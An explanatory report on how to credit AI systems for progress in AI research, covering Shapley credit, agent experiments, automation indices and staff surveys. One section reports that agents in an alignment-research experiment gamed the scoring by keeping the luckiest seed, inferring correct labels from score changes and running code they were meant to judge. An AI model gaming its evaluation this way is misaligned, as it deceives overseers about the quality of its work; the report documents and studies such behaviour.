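The starting code, like an old speedrun baseline, probably left a lot of room for improvement. A frontier laboratory's training code is presumably more like the heavily refined speedrun record that Claude Opus 4.8 improved by only 1.5%. Anthropic warns that the 52-fold figure is not a real-world training speedup and that its size depends heavily on the starting point.

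The comparison between models is more useful because the task stayed the same while the models improved. It shows that later models are much better at making and testing changes towards a fixed goal. Anthropic chose the goal, wrote the checks and reported the scores, and it has not announced any outside verification.

### Whether small-scale findings hold up in larger models

Google measured the effect of AlphaEvolve's kernel on Gemini's own training, so that result needed no extrapolation from smaller models. Most of the other improvements were measured on models of 4 billion parameters or fewer. Zhou and colleagues chose a small model so that the agents could train it many times, and they haven't tested whether the resulting recipe works on a larger one.

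PostTrainBench offers limited evidence on whether larger models are harder to post-train. Based on the official scores that Gao and colleagues reproduce, Claude Opus 4.8 closed about 53% of the gap for both Qwen3-1.7B and Qwen3-4B. But the agent developed a new recipe for each model, so the result doesn't show whether a recipe found on the smaller one would suit the larger one. Both models are also very small compared with frontier models.

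One discouraging example is Anthropic's experiment on supervising stronger models, where the agents' method did not transfer cleanly to production-scale models. Small experiments can also miss methods that help only in larger models, as with the scale-dependent gains in pretraining.

Researchers could test Athanor's recipe on a larger raw model without repeating the whole search, because the final model descends from only 22 of the other 173 models that the agents fully evaluated. Repeating just those training steps on the larger model would show whether the sequence of methods still works and whether the repair for repetitive answers is still useful.

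The training data may be harder to carry over. Athanor's agents relied on reasoning examples that a stronger model had written, but a developer training the world's strongest model has no stronger model to write them. Its agents would have to get equally good examples elsewhere, perhaps from people or from the new model's own successful attempts.

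## Dividing credit when people and AI work together

Inside AI companies, researchers and AI systems often work on the same problem at the same time. If neither affected the other, each could be credited with what it would have achieved alone. But an AI that can test fifty ideas overnight makes a researcher with good ideas more productive, and the researcher's ideas keep the AI from spending that time on bad ones. Part of the gain exists only because they worked together, and it isn't obvious how to divide the credit for that part.

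### A 1.6-fold gain with two contributors

Suppose a company spends six months improving its training methods. Its researchers alone would have made training 1.2 times as efficient, and the AI alone would have made it 1.1 times as efficient. Together they make it 1.6 times as efficient. (These numbers are invented.) If the separate gains had multiplied, the total would have been 1.32, so working together added another factor of 1.21.

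| | Gain | Logarithm | Share of the joint gain |
|---|---|---|---|
| People alone | 1.2-fold | 0.182 | 39% |
| AI alone | 1.1-fold | 0.095 | 20% |
| Extra gain from working together | 1.21-fold | 0.192 | 41% |
| Both together | 1.6-fold | 0.470 | 100% |

Removal credit is the part of the gain that would disappear without one of the contributors. Without people, the gain would drop from 1.6-fold to 1.1-fold, and without AI it would drop to 1.2-fold:

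people: ln(1.6/1.1) / ln 1.6 = 0.375 / 0.470 = 80%

AI: ln(1.6/1.2) / ln 1.6 = 0.288 / 0.470 = 61%

The two shares add up to 141% because each includes the whole 41% that came from working together. A company can still use the AI's share to decide whether to keep paying for it, since 61% of the gain would disappear without it. But removal credit can't divide a prize or a percentage of progress. *The Shapley Value*, a set of course slides by Jackson, Leyton-Brown and Shoham, gives the extreme case of a project that succeeds only if everybody takes part, where each participant's removal credit would be 100%.

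Shapley credit avoids this by imagining that the contributors join one at a time. If people come first, they add 0.182 and the AI then adds 0.288. If the AI comes first, it adds 0.095 and people then add 0.375. Averaging the two orders gives

people: (0.182 + 0.375) / 2 = 0.279, or 59%

AI: (0.288 + 0.095) / 2 = 0.191, or 41%

With two contributors, the Shapley value always gives each its solo gain plus half of the extra. Another rule, dividing the extra in proportion to the solo gains, would give people 66% and the AI 34%. The choice of rule matters more if the AI achieves nothing by itself, which is realistic for an agent that needs somebody to set the problem. The proportional rule then gives the AI no credit, while the Shapley value still gives it 31%.

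### The axioms behind the Shapley value

Lloyd Shapley derived his rule in a 1953 paper from a few conditions that a fair division should meet. Encyclopedia of Mathematics' *Shapley value* lists three: efficiency, symmetry and linearity. Its version of efficiency includes a condition that later authors, such as Neyman (1989), in *Uniqueness of the Shapley Value*, state separately as the null player axiom. In plain words, the four conditions are:

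- Efficiency: the shares add up to the whole gain.
- Symmetry: contributors who would add the same amount to every possible team get equal shares.
- Null player: a contributor who would add nothing to any team gets nothing.
- Linearity: if the gains from two projects add up, so do each contributor's credits for them.

Only the Shapley value meets all four conditions, so anyone who accepts them has to accept the 59% and 41% split. But several of the conditions are doubtful for research by people and AI.

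Efficiency means that the listed contributors share the whole gain, even if someone outside the list deserves part of it. In METR's classification of the NanoGPT speedrun, about 55% of the logarithmic gain came from ideas taken directly from a paper or library. If the company's improvements came from similar sources, the researchers and the AI would be dividing credit that partly belongs to other people.

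The two orders count equally because of symmetry, although only one of them could have happened. People built the AI and gave it the task, so they came first. Using only that order would give the AI 61% of the credit and people 39%, because whoever joins last receives the whole benefit of working together. The reverse order would give the AI 20%. The 41% is a compromise between these figures, and no measurement could show that it is the right share.

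The null player axiom rules out credit only for a contributor who could not have added anything. If people made the entire 1.6-fold gain while the AI sat idle, but the AI could have made the same gain alone, the Shapley value would still give the AI half the credit. A company that wants to know who found its improvements therefore also needs a record of the work.

Linearity suits the logarithmic scale when improvements are independent, because their logarithms add. It is less useful when improvements interact, as better data and better recipes did in Patel and Han's experiments, because credits calculated separately for each improvement would not add up to the right credit for the whole model. Rejecting linearity doesn't necessarily mean rejecting the formula, because mathematicians have shown that the same formula follows if one replaces both linearity and the null player axiom with the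 requirement that a contributor's credit depend only on what that contributor would add to each team.

In practice, the company observes only the 1.6 and has to estimate the other two numbers. An error in either changes the shares. If people alone would have achieved 1.3-fold instead of 1.2-fold, the AI's Shapley credit falls from 41% to 32%.

### How much later people would have got there

Removal credit compares two results at the same date. Time-saved credit is the delay before people would have reached the same result without AI. If the researchers in the example had continued to improve efficiency 1.2-fold every six months, they would have reached 1.6-fold after

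6 × ln 1.6 / ln 1.2 = 15.5 months

so the AI brought the result forward by about nine and a half months.

This measure can separate having an idea from carrying it out. Suppose the AI came up with one change in the final recipe, which gives a 1.15-fold gain. Removing that change would reduce the total gain by 30% on a log scale. But if a researcher would have had the same idea two weeks later, the AI gets only two weeks of credit for it. If the other nine months of its credit came from faster coding and testing, the AI deserves little credit for ideas and a lot for speed. Anthropic quotes an employee who describes a similar division of labour, in which people have the ideas and the models implement, test and evaluate them about ten times faster than before.

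Estimates of time saved often measure labour rather than delay. In April 2026, Claude made more than 800 fixes that cut one class of errors at Anthropic by a factor of a thousand, and the supervising engineer estimated that a person would have needed four years. Forty-eight engineers could in principle have done the same work in a month. Anthropic also presents the fixes as work that would not have happened otherwise, so nobody was going to spend those four years. A better example of reduced delay is the routine upgrade that crashed tens of thousands of Anthropic's training jobs. Somebody had to fix that immediately, and Claude found the cause in about two hours instead of the usual two to three days.

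How much credit the AI deserves also depends on whether we are measuring its company's progress or the whole field's. If a competitor would have published the same improvement three months later, the field got it at most three months earlier because of the AI, even if the company's own researchers would have needed much longer to find it.

### When both sides need the same processors

The 1.6-fold gain assumes that the company has enough computing power to test the ideas that people and AI come up with. If its processors are already busy, the AI's experiments have to wait or displace the researchers'. Suppose that people and AI could each still achieve their solo gains, but together they now achieve only a 1.25-fold gain.

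| | People | AI | Sum |
|---|---|---|---|
| Removal credit, joint gain of 1.6 | 80% | 61% | 141% |
| Removal credit, joint gain of 1.25 | 57% | 18% | 75% |
| Shapley credit, joint gain of 1.6 | 59% | 41% | 100% |
| Shapley credit, joint gain of 1.25 | 69% | 31% | 100% |

The removal credits now add up to less than the whole, because each side could use the processors the other gave up. The AI still gets 31% under Shapley's rule, even though switching it off would make training only 4% less efficient. The time it saves drops from nine and a half months to about six weeks.

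Under such a limit, producing more ideas helps little, and an AI earns credit mainly by choosing better experiments or reducing the computing power each one needs. Anthropic expects computing power alone to determine the pace of progress if AI systems build their own successors.

One could also count the processors as a third contributor, since neither people nor AI would gain anything without them. With the original 1.6-fold gain, averaging over the six possible orders of adding the contributors gives the processors 43%, people 33% and the AI 24%. Choosing to count the processors almost halves the AI's share.

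### Nine agents and two researchers

Experiments that vary who contributes what can supply some of the missing numbers. Anthropic's April 2026 experiment on supervising stronger models, *Automated Weak-to-Strong Researcher* (Wen, Qiu and colleagues), comes close to this. It used a small model, the teacher, to train a larger one, the student. In the main task, the teacher guessed which of two chat replies people would prefer, and the student learned from those unreliable guesses. The score is the share of the performance gap closed between the teacher and a student trained on the correct answers.

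The two researchers reached 0.23 after seven days of tuning four published methods. The agents, nine copies of Claude Opus 4.6, reached 0.97 in five days, using 800 agent-hours in total. Their work cost about $18,000, or $22 per agent-hour, including computation.

People gave the agents the problem, the scoring system, the data, working code for the human-tuned methods, and a different research direction for each agent. The directions were deliberately vague, such as using tools for inspecting a model's internals or giving some training examples more weight. Anthropic's summary, *Automated Alignment Researchers* (2026), reports that a team without directions reached almost three times the human score, or just under 0.69. Removing the directions therefore lowered the score of 0.97 by at least 0.28, which gives them a removal credit of about 29%. Removing the agents would leave the researchers'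 0.23, a loss of 76%. These figures are rough because Wen and colleagues ran only one team of each kind.

The directions helped because the agents otherwise mostly tried the same few approaches, such as training the student on its own predictions. More detailed guidance made results worse in development runs, where agents that had to follow a fixed workflow did less well than agents that were free to run a small test of a doubtful assumption before committing to a full experiment. But the written workflows in AutoTrainess improved results on PostTrainBench, so how much human guidance helps depends on the task and the agent.

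The human score was a weak baseline because the researchers only tuned existing methods, while the agents could invent new ones and had far more time. One of the agents' methods kept only the training examples where the teacher's prediction fitted the way the student already grouped similar texts. It scored 0.75, and Wen and colleagues describe it as one of a few ideas that seemed alien to them. They had also expected several of the successful directions to fail.

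The agents were not much cheaper in total either. Two people working eight hours a day for seven days would cost $16,800, not counting computation, at the $150 an hour that Anthropic paid researchers in a later experiment.

### Whether the agents' methods transferred

The agents could submit answers for scoring as often as they liked, which let them tune their methods to the test. Wen and colleagues therefore tried the best method on two other tasks, allowing changes only to its settings. It scored 0.94 on judging mathematical answers and 0.47 on judging computer code, about twice the human baseline. A second method scored 0.75 on mathematics but made the student worse at judging code.

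Wen and colleagues then used one of the agents' methods to train Claude Sonnet 4 on Anthropic's production systems. Performance improved by half a point, which was within the noise. Anthropic's summary calls this the agents' most effective method, but Wen and colleagues identify it as one that had scored 0.78, below another method's 0.97. The failure is therefore weaker evidence against the 0.97 method than the summary suggests, though there is no evidence that the 0.97 method would have worked.

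People also had to catch the agents' cheating. Some agents trained with many random seeds and kept the luckiest result. Others changed one answer at a time and worked out the correct labels from the change in score. On the coding task, agents ran the programs they were supposed to judge. The researchers hadn't predicted any of these tricks, but they disqualified the entries they caught. Without their checks, the scores would have been higher and the research worse, so removal credit based on the scores alone would miss the value of the checking.

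Anthropic says it deliberately chose a problem that was unusually easy to automate because it had a single objective measure of success. People therefore contributed to the agents' success by choosing the problem, even before they wrote any directions.

### Thirty proposals from 28 researchers

Anthropic's next experiment compared agents with a much larger group of people. In *Automated Researchers Can Mitigate Well-characterized Alignment Failures*, Chen, Wen and Kirchner (2026) gave teams of five Claude Opus 4.8 agents one fault at a time to reduce in a small open model. The ten faults included deception, sycophancy (agreeing with a user's mistaken belief) and giving in to jailbreaks (prompts that try to get around a model's safeguards). An agent proposed a training method, trained the model for about half an hour on one processor, and received a score that combined three to five benchmarks.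 A method scored zero if it failed to improve any one benchmark or clearly damaged the model's general abilities.

The 28 researchers had worked in AI safety for 2.5 years on average, and each had written a paper on at least one of the faults. They had up to eight hours per proposal and produced 30 proposals covering seven faults. Chen and colleagues implemented every proposal and ran the training for each one with three random seeds. For each of the seven faults, the agents found a method that beat the best human proposal, taking 6.4 hours on average.

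This comparison favors the agents, and Chen and colleagues do not treat it as a direct contest. The agents could see the results of their experiments and try again, while the researchers never saw a result. For three of the faults, no human proposal both passed the check on general abilities and scored above zero. A researcher might have fixed some of those proposals after a single failed run. The agents' result is also the best of roughly 150 noisy scores. The experiment measures the value of seeing results and trying again at least as much as the quality of the ideas.

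The researchers earned $150 an hour, so a proposal cost up to $1,200. An agent cost about $4 an hour in model usage, so five agents working for the full 48 hours would cost $960. The agent figures exclude the cost of processors, which the April figure of $22 an hour included, and the work people did to choose and check the benchmarks before the agents started.

For deception, the best human proposal and the best agent method shared the central idea of training the model to give the answer it would honestly give without pressure, even when a prompt pushes it to say something else. The human proposal focused on prompts that had actually changed the model's answer. The agent paired prompts that differed only in whether they contained a true or a false statement, so that the model would not learn to contradict everything. The agent deserves credit for the pairing and for testing it, but its time-saved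 credit for the central idea is close to zero because a person had thought of that too.

### Starting agents from human proposals

Chen and colleagues then used the same proposals to compare directions chosen by humans with directions chosen by agents. They started each of 30 new runs with one human proposal, which the agents had to implement faithfully before they could abandon it for a method that clearly worked better. In another 30 runs, the agents chose their own direction. The two groups performed about equally well.

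Giving each of the five agents in a team a different proposal did not help either. In a test on jailbreaks, with seven runs of each kind, these teams started with a wider range of methods, but the difference disappeared after about 20 attempts. The teams without any human proposal finished slightly ahead, but the gap was well within the margin of error.

An individual proposal was therefore close to a null player in this setting, partly because the agents already had many researchers' published ideas. Both groups of agents read the same survey of published research, so comparing them doesn't measure the value of human ideas as a whole. In the sycophancy runs, 98% of the agents' methods trained the model on its own non-sycophantic answers, building on a technique that people had published in 2023. When Chen and colleagues removed the survey from a sycophancy run, the score fell from 29.4%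 to 20.7%, though they ran each version only once.

This may also explain why human directions helped in April but not in August. The April agents each had only a vague direction and the code for a few earlier methods, so they used the direction to decide where to look. By August, the survey provided much of that guidance.

### What the choice of benchmarks contributed

Chen and colleagues also tested how much the results depended on the people who framed the task. They had one team reduce prompt injection, in which a model obeys instructions hidden in the text it is processing, using a single benchmark instead of several. The team's best method closed 71% of the gap to a perfect score on that benchmark. On two other benchmarks, it closed 2% of the gap on one and widened the gap by 12% on the other. Three larger teams working on jailbreaks also made almost no average improvement on benchmarks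 they had not been scored on.

When the agents worked with several benchmarks, the best methods for all ten faults also worked on a benchmark the agents had never seen. The methods selected for further testing still helped in models 1.8 to 4.7 times as large, and generally in open-ended audits where another AI tried to provoke the fault over several turns. Most of the transferable gain would therefore disappear without the people's choice of benchmarks, and much of it without the agents. Removal credit would count some of the gain twice, as in the 1.6-fold example.

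The test closest to real model development used a weaker model to train a stronger one. Claude Sonnet 5 spent about 60 hours creating training data for an early version of Claude Opus 4.8. Its best attempt used about 2,400 examples, and the resulting model scored 65% on an audit of the ten faults, compared with 72% for the released model. But the early version had already received some safety training, the released model had to meet many other requirements, and Sonnet 5 was working towards the same audit used to measure its success.

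Chen and colleagues first posted the work as *Automated Researchers Can Reliably Mitigate Alignment Failures*. The later title drops "reliably" and limits the claim to well-characterised failures. The limit matters because, as *Automated alignment is harder than you think* (2026) argues, much safety research has no dependable score, and its results can look convincing while containing errors that neither people nor agents notice. In such work, nobody knows how large the gain is, so nobody can calculate anyone's share of it.

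### Choosing the next step

Anthropic compared the next research steps chosen by Claude models and by researchers, a comparison that isolates a single decision within a project. The cases came from sessions between January and March 2026 in which researchers worked with Claude on open-ended problems, such as finding out why a training run kept crashing. In the 129 moments where a researcher had gone on a detour, Anthropic found that Claude Opus 4.5, the best model in November 2025, chose a better next step than the researcher 51% of the time. Claude Mythos Preview did so 64% of the time in April 2026.

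With 129 cases, each percentage has a standard error of about 4 points. The 13-point improvement is therefore probably real, but its size is uncertain.

How often a model would choose better in ordinary work depends on how often researchers choose badly, since the models won only about 20% of the time where the researcher had chosen well. If that figure holds for Mythos Preview, it would win most comparisons only if more than 68% of researchers' decisions were of the bad kind:

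0.64p + 0.20(1 − p) = 0.5, so p = 0.68

Hindsight also affects both results. The judge, another Claude that could see how the session ended, saw the outcome of the researcher's step but had to estimate the outcome of the model's suggestion. This makes the model's suggestion look better when the researcher's step failed and worse when the researcher's step succeeded.

A researcher doesn't have to accept every suggestion. Someone who could always tell which of two steps was better would gain from the model in both sets of cases. The model would deserve credit for proposing the better steps and the researcher for recognising them, since the improvement would be lost without either. How much they would gain in practice depends on how well the researcher can judge a step without knowing how the session ends, and Anthropic's comparison did not test that.

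## Crediting AI from work records, ratings and surveys

An AI company can't repeat six months of research without AI to see how much slower it would have gone. It has to estimate the AI's contribution from records such as code, transcripts of sessions with coding agents and internal messages, and from the impressions of staff. This evidence is mostly about how the work was carried out, with much less about who proposed an idea, who chose it over the alternatives, and who judged the result.

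| Evidence | What it measures | Who judges | What it mostly misses |
|---|---|---|---|
| Merged code | Lines attributed to an AI | Attribution software | Proposing, choosing and judging |
| Session transcripts | Tasks completed without correction | An AI | Choosing the task, and judging whether the result matters |
| Automation ratings | Share of work that an AI leads | An AI reading internal records | Who proposed and chose the idea |
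| Staff surveys | Estimated gain in productivity | Employees | Any distinction between the four roles |

### Merged code

Anthropic's software attributed over 80% of the lines of code merged into production in May 2026 to Claude, up from the low single digits before Claude Code, the company's coding agent, came out in February 2025. In a note to *When AI builds itself*, Anthropic calls the figure conservative because the software misses some of Claude's lines and the remainder includes auto-generated code that no person typed. Anthropic's leaders have given estimates of 90% or more, but those estimates also include scripts and experimental code. The difference matters for research because people often test ideas in code that never reaches production.

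A share of 80% doesn't mean that Claude took over 80% of the work engineers used to do. If an engineer merged 100 lines a day in 2024 and now merges 800, an eightfold increase typical of engineers at Anthropic, at least 640 of those lines would be Claude's. Even if Claude had taken over all 100 of the original lines, the other 540 would be code that nobody used to write. How much credit Claude deserves for those 540 lines depends on what they are for.

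Thomas Kwa, a researcher at METR, has considered what the eightfold increase implies about research. Suppose every project needs coding and other work, such as reading and planning, in a fixed proportion. If the other work took half the week before AI, the amount of code could at most double, because by then the other work would fill the whole week. An eightfold increase would be possible only if the other work had taken at most an eighth of the week.

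That seems low for a researcher. Either people now use code in place of other work, for instance by running ten quick experiments instead of thinking hard about one, or much of the extra code adds little. Kwa notes that others at METR disagree with his assumptions and his conclusion. A reader commenting on his post describes something similar in product development, where faster coding lets a team test more ideas but good ideas turn up about as often as before.

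More code means more review, and Anthropic reports that human review has become a bottleneck. Claude now also reviews every proposed change. In a retrospective analysis, Anthropic found that these automated reviews would have caught about a third of the bugs behind past incidents on claude.ai. Finding bugs is a narrower task than judging whether a research result is real. A count of authored lines leaves out review, whether Claude or a person does it.

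### Transcripts of coding sessions

A transcript records more of what happened, because it includes the user's instructions and corrections. Anthropic has a separate Claude read Claude Code sessions and count a session as successful if the agent clearly did what the user asked without needing correction. On the most open-ended tasks, where the engineer isn't sure what the answer looks like, the success rate rose from 26% to 76% in the six months to May 2026.

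This measure doesn't account for whether the user's request was worthwhile. If a researcher asks for a pointless experiment and Claude runs it perfectly, the session counts as a success. A session may also have no corrections because the user didn't check the result closely. Staff may check less as they come to trust the agent, which would raise the success rate even if the work had not improved.

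The tasks also change. As people learn what Claude can do, they may give it harder problems or describe problems in a way that suits it. Anthropic warns that such changes can cause short-term fluctuations. A 50-point rise is probably too large to be only a short-term fluctuation, but it measures how well Claude fulfils requests, not how well it chooses what to work on. Anthropic's comparison of next research steps used the same kind of transcript to measure that choice more directly.

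### Anthropic's automation index

Anthropic's *Measurements for understanding the pace of AI development inside frontier labs* (September 2026) introduces the Anthropic R&D Automation Index, an attempt to measure research work as a whole that the company describes as a prototype. According to Mint's *AI's role in building AI surging* (2026), Anthropic examined internal work records, including Slack messages, and rated the work on a scale Epoch AI developed.

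The scale has six levels, from AL0 to AL5. Anthropic published the share of work at AL4 and the share at AL3 or above, which together imply the ranges in this table.

| Level | What the AI does | Share of AI R&D in August 2026 |
|---|---|---|
| AL0 to AL2 | Anything from nothing to less than collaboration | Under 10% |
| AL3, "collaborates" | Large parts of a task, under close human direction | 64–74% |
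| AL4, "leads" | Most of a task from a high-level prompt, while a person supervises | 26% |
| AL5 | The whole task, with no person involved | None |

At AL5, an AI would cover all four research roles by identifying a problem, deciding what work the problem required, developing and testing a solution, and putting it into use. AL4 doesn't require the AI to propose or choose anything. A researcher could ask Claude to test whether a new optimizer beats the current one, or just to make training more efficient. Claude might complete most of the work and get the same rating in both cases, but the researcher supplied the idea in the first.

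The index therefore measures how work gets done, and a company could reach 100% at AL4 while people still had every important idea. It also doesn't measure speed. Suppose that the 26% consisted of tasks that used to take 26% of researchers' time. If Claude now did those tasks instantly and everything else took as long as before, researchers would finish their work

1 / (1 − 0.26) = 1.35

times as fast. The actual gain could be larger, because Claude also speeds up the work at AL3, or smaller, because supervising Claude takes time.

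Any single percentage for automation also depends on how much weight each task gets. OpenAI's success rates for agents working by themselves (79% for monitoring training runs, 35% for launching them and 25% for serving code) measure something different, but they illustrate how much the weights can matter. If monitoring gets half of the weight and the other two tasks get a quarter each, the average is 54.5%. If serving code gets half instead, the same rates average 41%.

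### The rise from under 1% to 26%

In February 2026, the index was below 1%. It may have risen so steeply partly because it counts only tasks that cross a threshold. A task adds nothing to the AL4 share if the model needs close direction for most of it, but the whole task counts once a slightly better model can do it from a high-level prompt. Many tasks can therefore cross the threshold within a few months even if the models improve steadily.

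This makes the index hard to extrapolate, and its two readings are compatible with very different paths. If the February value was 1%, a straight line gives 51% in February 2027. If task difficulty is instead normally distributed and Claude's ability rises steadily along that scale, the same readings give about 85%. Neither calculation allows for the remaining tasks being hard for a different reason, such as needing research judgement. Benjamin Todd, who writes about AI forecasting, has nonetheless projected that Claude will lead Anthropic's internal research by mid-2027 and that near-full automation is plausible by the end of that year. The blogger thezvi quotes the projection approvingly in *AI R&D Is Accelerating Towards Potential RSI in 2027* (2026).

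Anthropic also used its own models to produce the ratings. According to Business Today's *Anthropic says Claude now leads 26% of its AI R&D work* (2026), the company acknowledges that using AI to evaluate AI-generated work is risky and that no standard method exists.

The low February reading is some reassurance that the rater rarely mislabelled lower-level work as AL4. If it had done so 10% of the time, the index would have been around 10% even with no genuine AL4 work, so its error rate in February must have been below 1%. The error rate could have been higher in August, when many more tasks were close to the threshold. The February reading is also a weaker check if a different model rated the August work.

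The choice of records may cause a larger bias. Agents log everything they do, but a researcher may have an idea in the shower or settle on an experiment over lunch, and Slack would contain only what people wrote down afterwards. A rater using these records could easily see that Claude ran an experiment but miss why anyone wanted it. The records can also give researchers too much credit, as when one posts an idea as their own after Codex or Claude suggested it in a private session.

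Outside evaluators could settle some of this by rating a random sample of tasks themselves and asking the people involved where each idea came from. Anthropic plans to give such evaluators access comparable to that of its own risk assessment teams, and to have them monitor measurements such as the index.

### The poll of 130 researchers

A company can also survey its employees. In March 2026, Anthropic polled 130 people across its research teams. The median respondent estimated that they produced about four times as much output with Mythos Preview as they would without any AI models, on the kinds of projects they would have worked on anyway.

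Anthropic thinks the true gain was somewhat lower. Many respondents may not have thought carefully about the definition, and earlier research by METR found that developers can overestimate how much AI helps them. Even so, Anthropic considers it plausible that a significant fraction of its technical staff do their core work several times faster.

Much depends on what "four times as much output" means. Suppose an engineer used to spend half of each week coding and half on everything else. AI makes her coding ten times as fast, and she keeps the same hours but produces ten times as much code. Without AI, this week's work would take her

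10 × 0.5 + 0.5 = 5.5 weeks.

She could honestly report that she is 5.5 times as productive. But if her projects need code and other work in the old proportion, most of the extra code is of little use. She would do better to spend less time coding, and could then complete projects only

1 / (0.05 + 0.5) = 1.8 times as fast.

Anthropic's wording excludes projects that people took on only because AI made them easy, but not extra code within projects they would have done anyway. Some respondents may therefore have given an answer closer to 5.5 than to 1.8.

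Redwood Research's *If Mythos actually made Anthropic employees 4x more productive* (2026) distinguishes four things a claim like Anthropic's could mean. Redwood, an AI safety nonprofit, was responding to the Mythos Preview system card, which gave the fourfold figure with very little information about the survey.

- Serial labour acceleration is the speed-up of all employees, in everything they do, that would be as valuable to the company as its AI.
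- Parallel labour acceleration is the increase in staff that would be as valuable, if the new people had similar skills and knowledge to the existing ones.
- Current work acceleration is how much slower last week's work would have been without AI. The engineer's 5.5 is an example.
- The fraction of work done by AI includes measures such as the share of code that an AI wrote.

The same number represents a much larger benefit under the first definition than under the others. Redwood considers a tenfold serial acceleration far more useful than having AI do 90% of the work, although the latter might seem to let people do ten times as much. Adding staff also helps less than making staff faster, because some steps have to wait for others.

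OpenAI's November estimate that agents do 5.7 working days of work per researcher each calendar day is closest to the parallel definition. If those days were as productive as a colleague's, they would be like nearly six extra colleagues per researcher. But agents still need help with many jobs, so their days are probably worth much less.

### What a fourfold gain would do to progress

Redwood thinks it very unlikely that Anthropic had a fourfold serial acceleration. Even if it did, AI progress would speed up by much less than fourfold, because experiments also need computing power. Redwood's rough formula for the speed of research is

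labour acceleration^0.55 × growth in experiment compute^0.45

The exponents add up to 1, so research would go four times as fast if people worked four times as fast and also had four times as much computing power for experiments. If the computing power stays the same, research goes only 4^0.55, or about 2.1, times as fast.

Research isn't the only source of progress either. Redwood assumes that about two-thirds of progress comes from better algorithms and one-third from using more computation in training, which faster research doesn't affect. The total is then

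2/3 × 2.15 + 1/3 ≈ 1.75

The exponents are guesses, and Redwood also finds values of 0.3 or 0.7 for labour somewhat plausible. This table gives the resulting speed of AI progress for several levels of labour acceleration. The 1.55-fold row is Redwood's low-confidence guess for Anthropic.

| Labour acceleration | Exponent 0.3 | Exponent 0.55 | Exponent 0.7 |
|---|---|---|---|
| 1.55-fold | 1.1 | 1.2 | 1.2 |
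| 4-fold | 1.3 | 1.8 | 2.1 |
| 12-fold | 1.7 | 2.9 | 4.1 |
| 40-fold | 2.3 | 5.4 | 9.2 |

The last row bears on Anthropic's estimate, in the system card, that doubling the pace of progress through this channel would take an uplift of about 40-fold, roughly ten times the one it observed. With any of the three exponents, a 40-fold uplift would more than double the pace, though Redwood trusts the formula only up to about 30-fold. Doubling the pace would take an uplift of about 5.3-fold with Redwood's preferred exponent and, by Redwood's account, about 8-fold in a model from the AI Futures Project, a forecasting group.

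Anthropic's claim makes more sense if its fourfold figure didn't mean serial acceleration. Redwood suspects that informed Anthropic employees would put serial acceleration at about 1.5-fold. If Redwood became convinced of a fourfold acceleration, its tentative median forecast for an AI that can automate coding would move from four years away to 1.3 years.

Later polls produced higher numbers. According to The Indian Express' *How is Anthropic using AI to speed up its own development* (2026), staff who used Anthropic's best internal model estimated they were around 12 times as productive as without AI, double what they had reported a few months earlier with Mythos 5. Infobae reports that METR considered these informal Slack polls very weak evidence, because staff put little effort into their answers and one person's productivity gain isn't the same as an acceleration of the whole company.

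Even if 12-fold were the true serial acceleration, Redwood's range of exponents would still allow AI progress to be anywhere from 1.7 to 4.1 times as fast. Comparing work with and without AI is also getting harder. One Anthropic employee said they hadn't written any code themselves for about five months, so their estimate of how long a task would take by hand relies on an increasingly old memory.

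### How METR assessed an earlier survey

Anthropic used a different staff survey in its February 2026 Risk Report, which argued that Claude Opus 4.6 posed a very low risk of catastrophe from automated research. METR reviewed that argument and concluded that the survey provided little evidence about the overall risk, citing its sample size, framing and coarse questions, and the difficulty of getting calibrated answers. Anthropic had also counted one missing response as negative.

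A small sample is a particular problem when the answer of interest is rare. Suppose a company asks 20 employees whether a model could replace a researcher on their team, and all say no. Even if the 20 are a random sample, up to 14% of all employees could plausibly disagree (the upper end of a 95% confidence range). Those who disagree might work on the tasks that the model does best. If one of the 20 never answered and was recorded as a "no", the survey could have missed its only "yes".

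Coarse answer options also lose information. If a survey asks only whether a model can replace a researcher, an employee has to give the same answer for a model that does 10% of the job and one that does 90%. METR recommended finer options, a larger sample and a different framing. It also criticised Anthropic's argument for overlooking that AI could speed up research substantially before automating it completely.

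METR still agreed that the risk from Opus 4.6 was very low, but it based this on other evidence, including its own evaluations and the lack of public reports that the model had automated any key field. METR's *Updated Review of "Risks from automated R&D" section* (2026) takes into account the changes Anthropic planned to make to the Risk Report and repeats the objections about calibration and partial automation.

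Redwood would rather survey employees who understand the different meanings of uplift and have thought about AI forecasting than a representative sample. This would reduce confusion about the question, but these employees may also share assumptions about how fast AI is advancing. Ideally, Redwood would have an outside organisation run the surveys the same way at every company.

### Records of who made the progress

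Anthropic has records that come closer to identifying who found an improvement. According to METR's description of its October 2026 investigation, quoted by thezvi, the investigators had access to attributions of progress to specific staff and internal documents on autonomous research contributions. They also saw surveys by team, code counts and spending on agents, and conducted about 15 interviews.

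An attribution to a named researcher is more useful than a line count, because it connects a person with a result. If the attributions covered every important improvement, and the researchers explained what AI had done for each, the company could give separate credit for proposing, choosing, carrying out and judging each one. Without those explanations, the attributions would credit researchers with ideas that Claude had suggested.

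Anthropic redacted the detailed description of this data, so outsiders can't tell how complete the attributions are. In a statement reproduced by ETV Bharat, Sam McCandlish said METR had concluded from its access that AI can't yet make the most important contributions to model training on its own. Based on its interviews about Mythos Preview, Anthropic had likewise credited human research with the gains it could identify.

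## Inferring AI's contribution from the pace of progress

If AI is speeding up research, models should be improving faster than they used to. An evaluator can test this by plotting past models' capabilities against their release dates, fitting a line, and checking whether the slope is steeper for recent models. Working out how much of any change AI caused is harder.

Models may improve faster because the developer bought more computing power, its researchers made a breakthrough, or the benchmarks changed. Progress can also stay steady even though AI is contributing to it. Suppose that progress would have slowed from 13.6 points a year to 9 because good ideas were running out, but AI made up the difference. The pace would stay the same, although AI caused a third of the progress. This may have happened at Anthropic, which in September 2026 described the internal use of its models as a key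 factor in maintaining its current rate of progress.

### The jump at Claude Mythos Preview

Anthropic introduced a measurement of this kind in its April 2026 system card for Claude Mythos Preview. The measurement uses Anthropic's own version of the Epoch Capabilities Index, which combines a model's scores on many benchmarks into one number. A statistical model places AI models and benchmarks on a single scale, so that an AI model should score 50% on a benchmark whose difficulty matches its capability. The shared scale lets researchers compare models that took different tests. Anthropic's version draws on about 300 models and hundreds of benchmarks, most of them internal.

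Anthropic's best models up to Claude Opus 4.6 had improved by about 13.6 points a year. Mythos Preview stood 5.8 points above that line, which put it about five months ahead of schedule:

5.8 / 13.6 × 12 = 5.1 months

Claude Opus 4.7, announced nine days later, was only 1.0 point above the line, within the margin of error. Whatever raised Mythos Preview's score apparently did not do the same for every model Anthropic was building. But Opus 4.7 came too soon to benefit much from Mythos Preview's help, so its score is weak evidence about whether Mythos Preview would speed up research.

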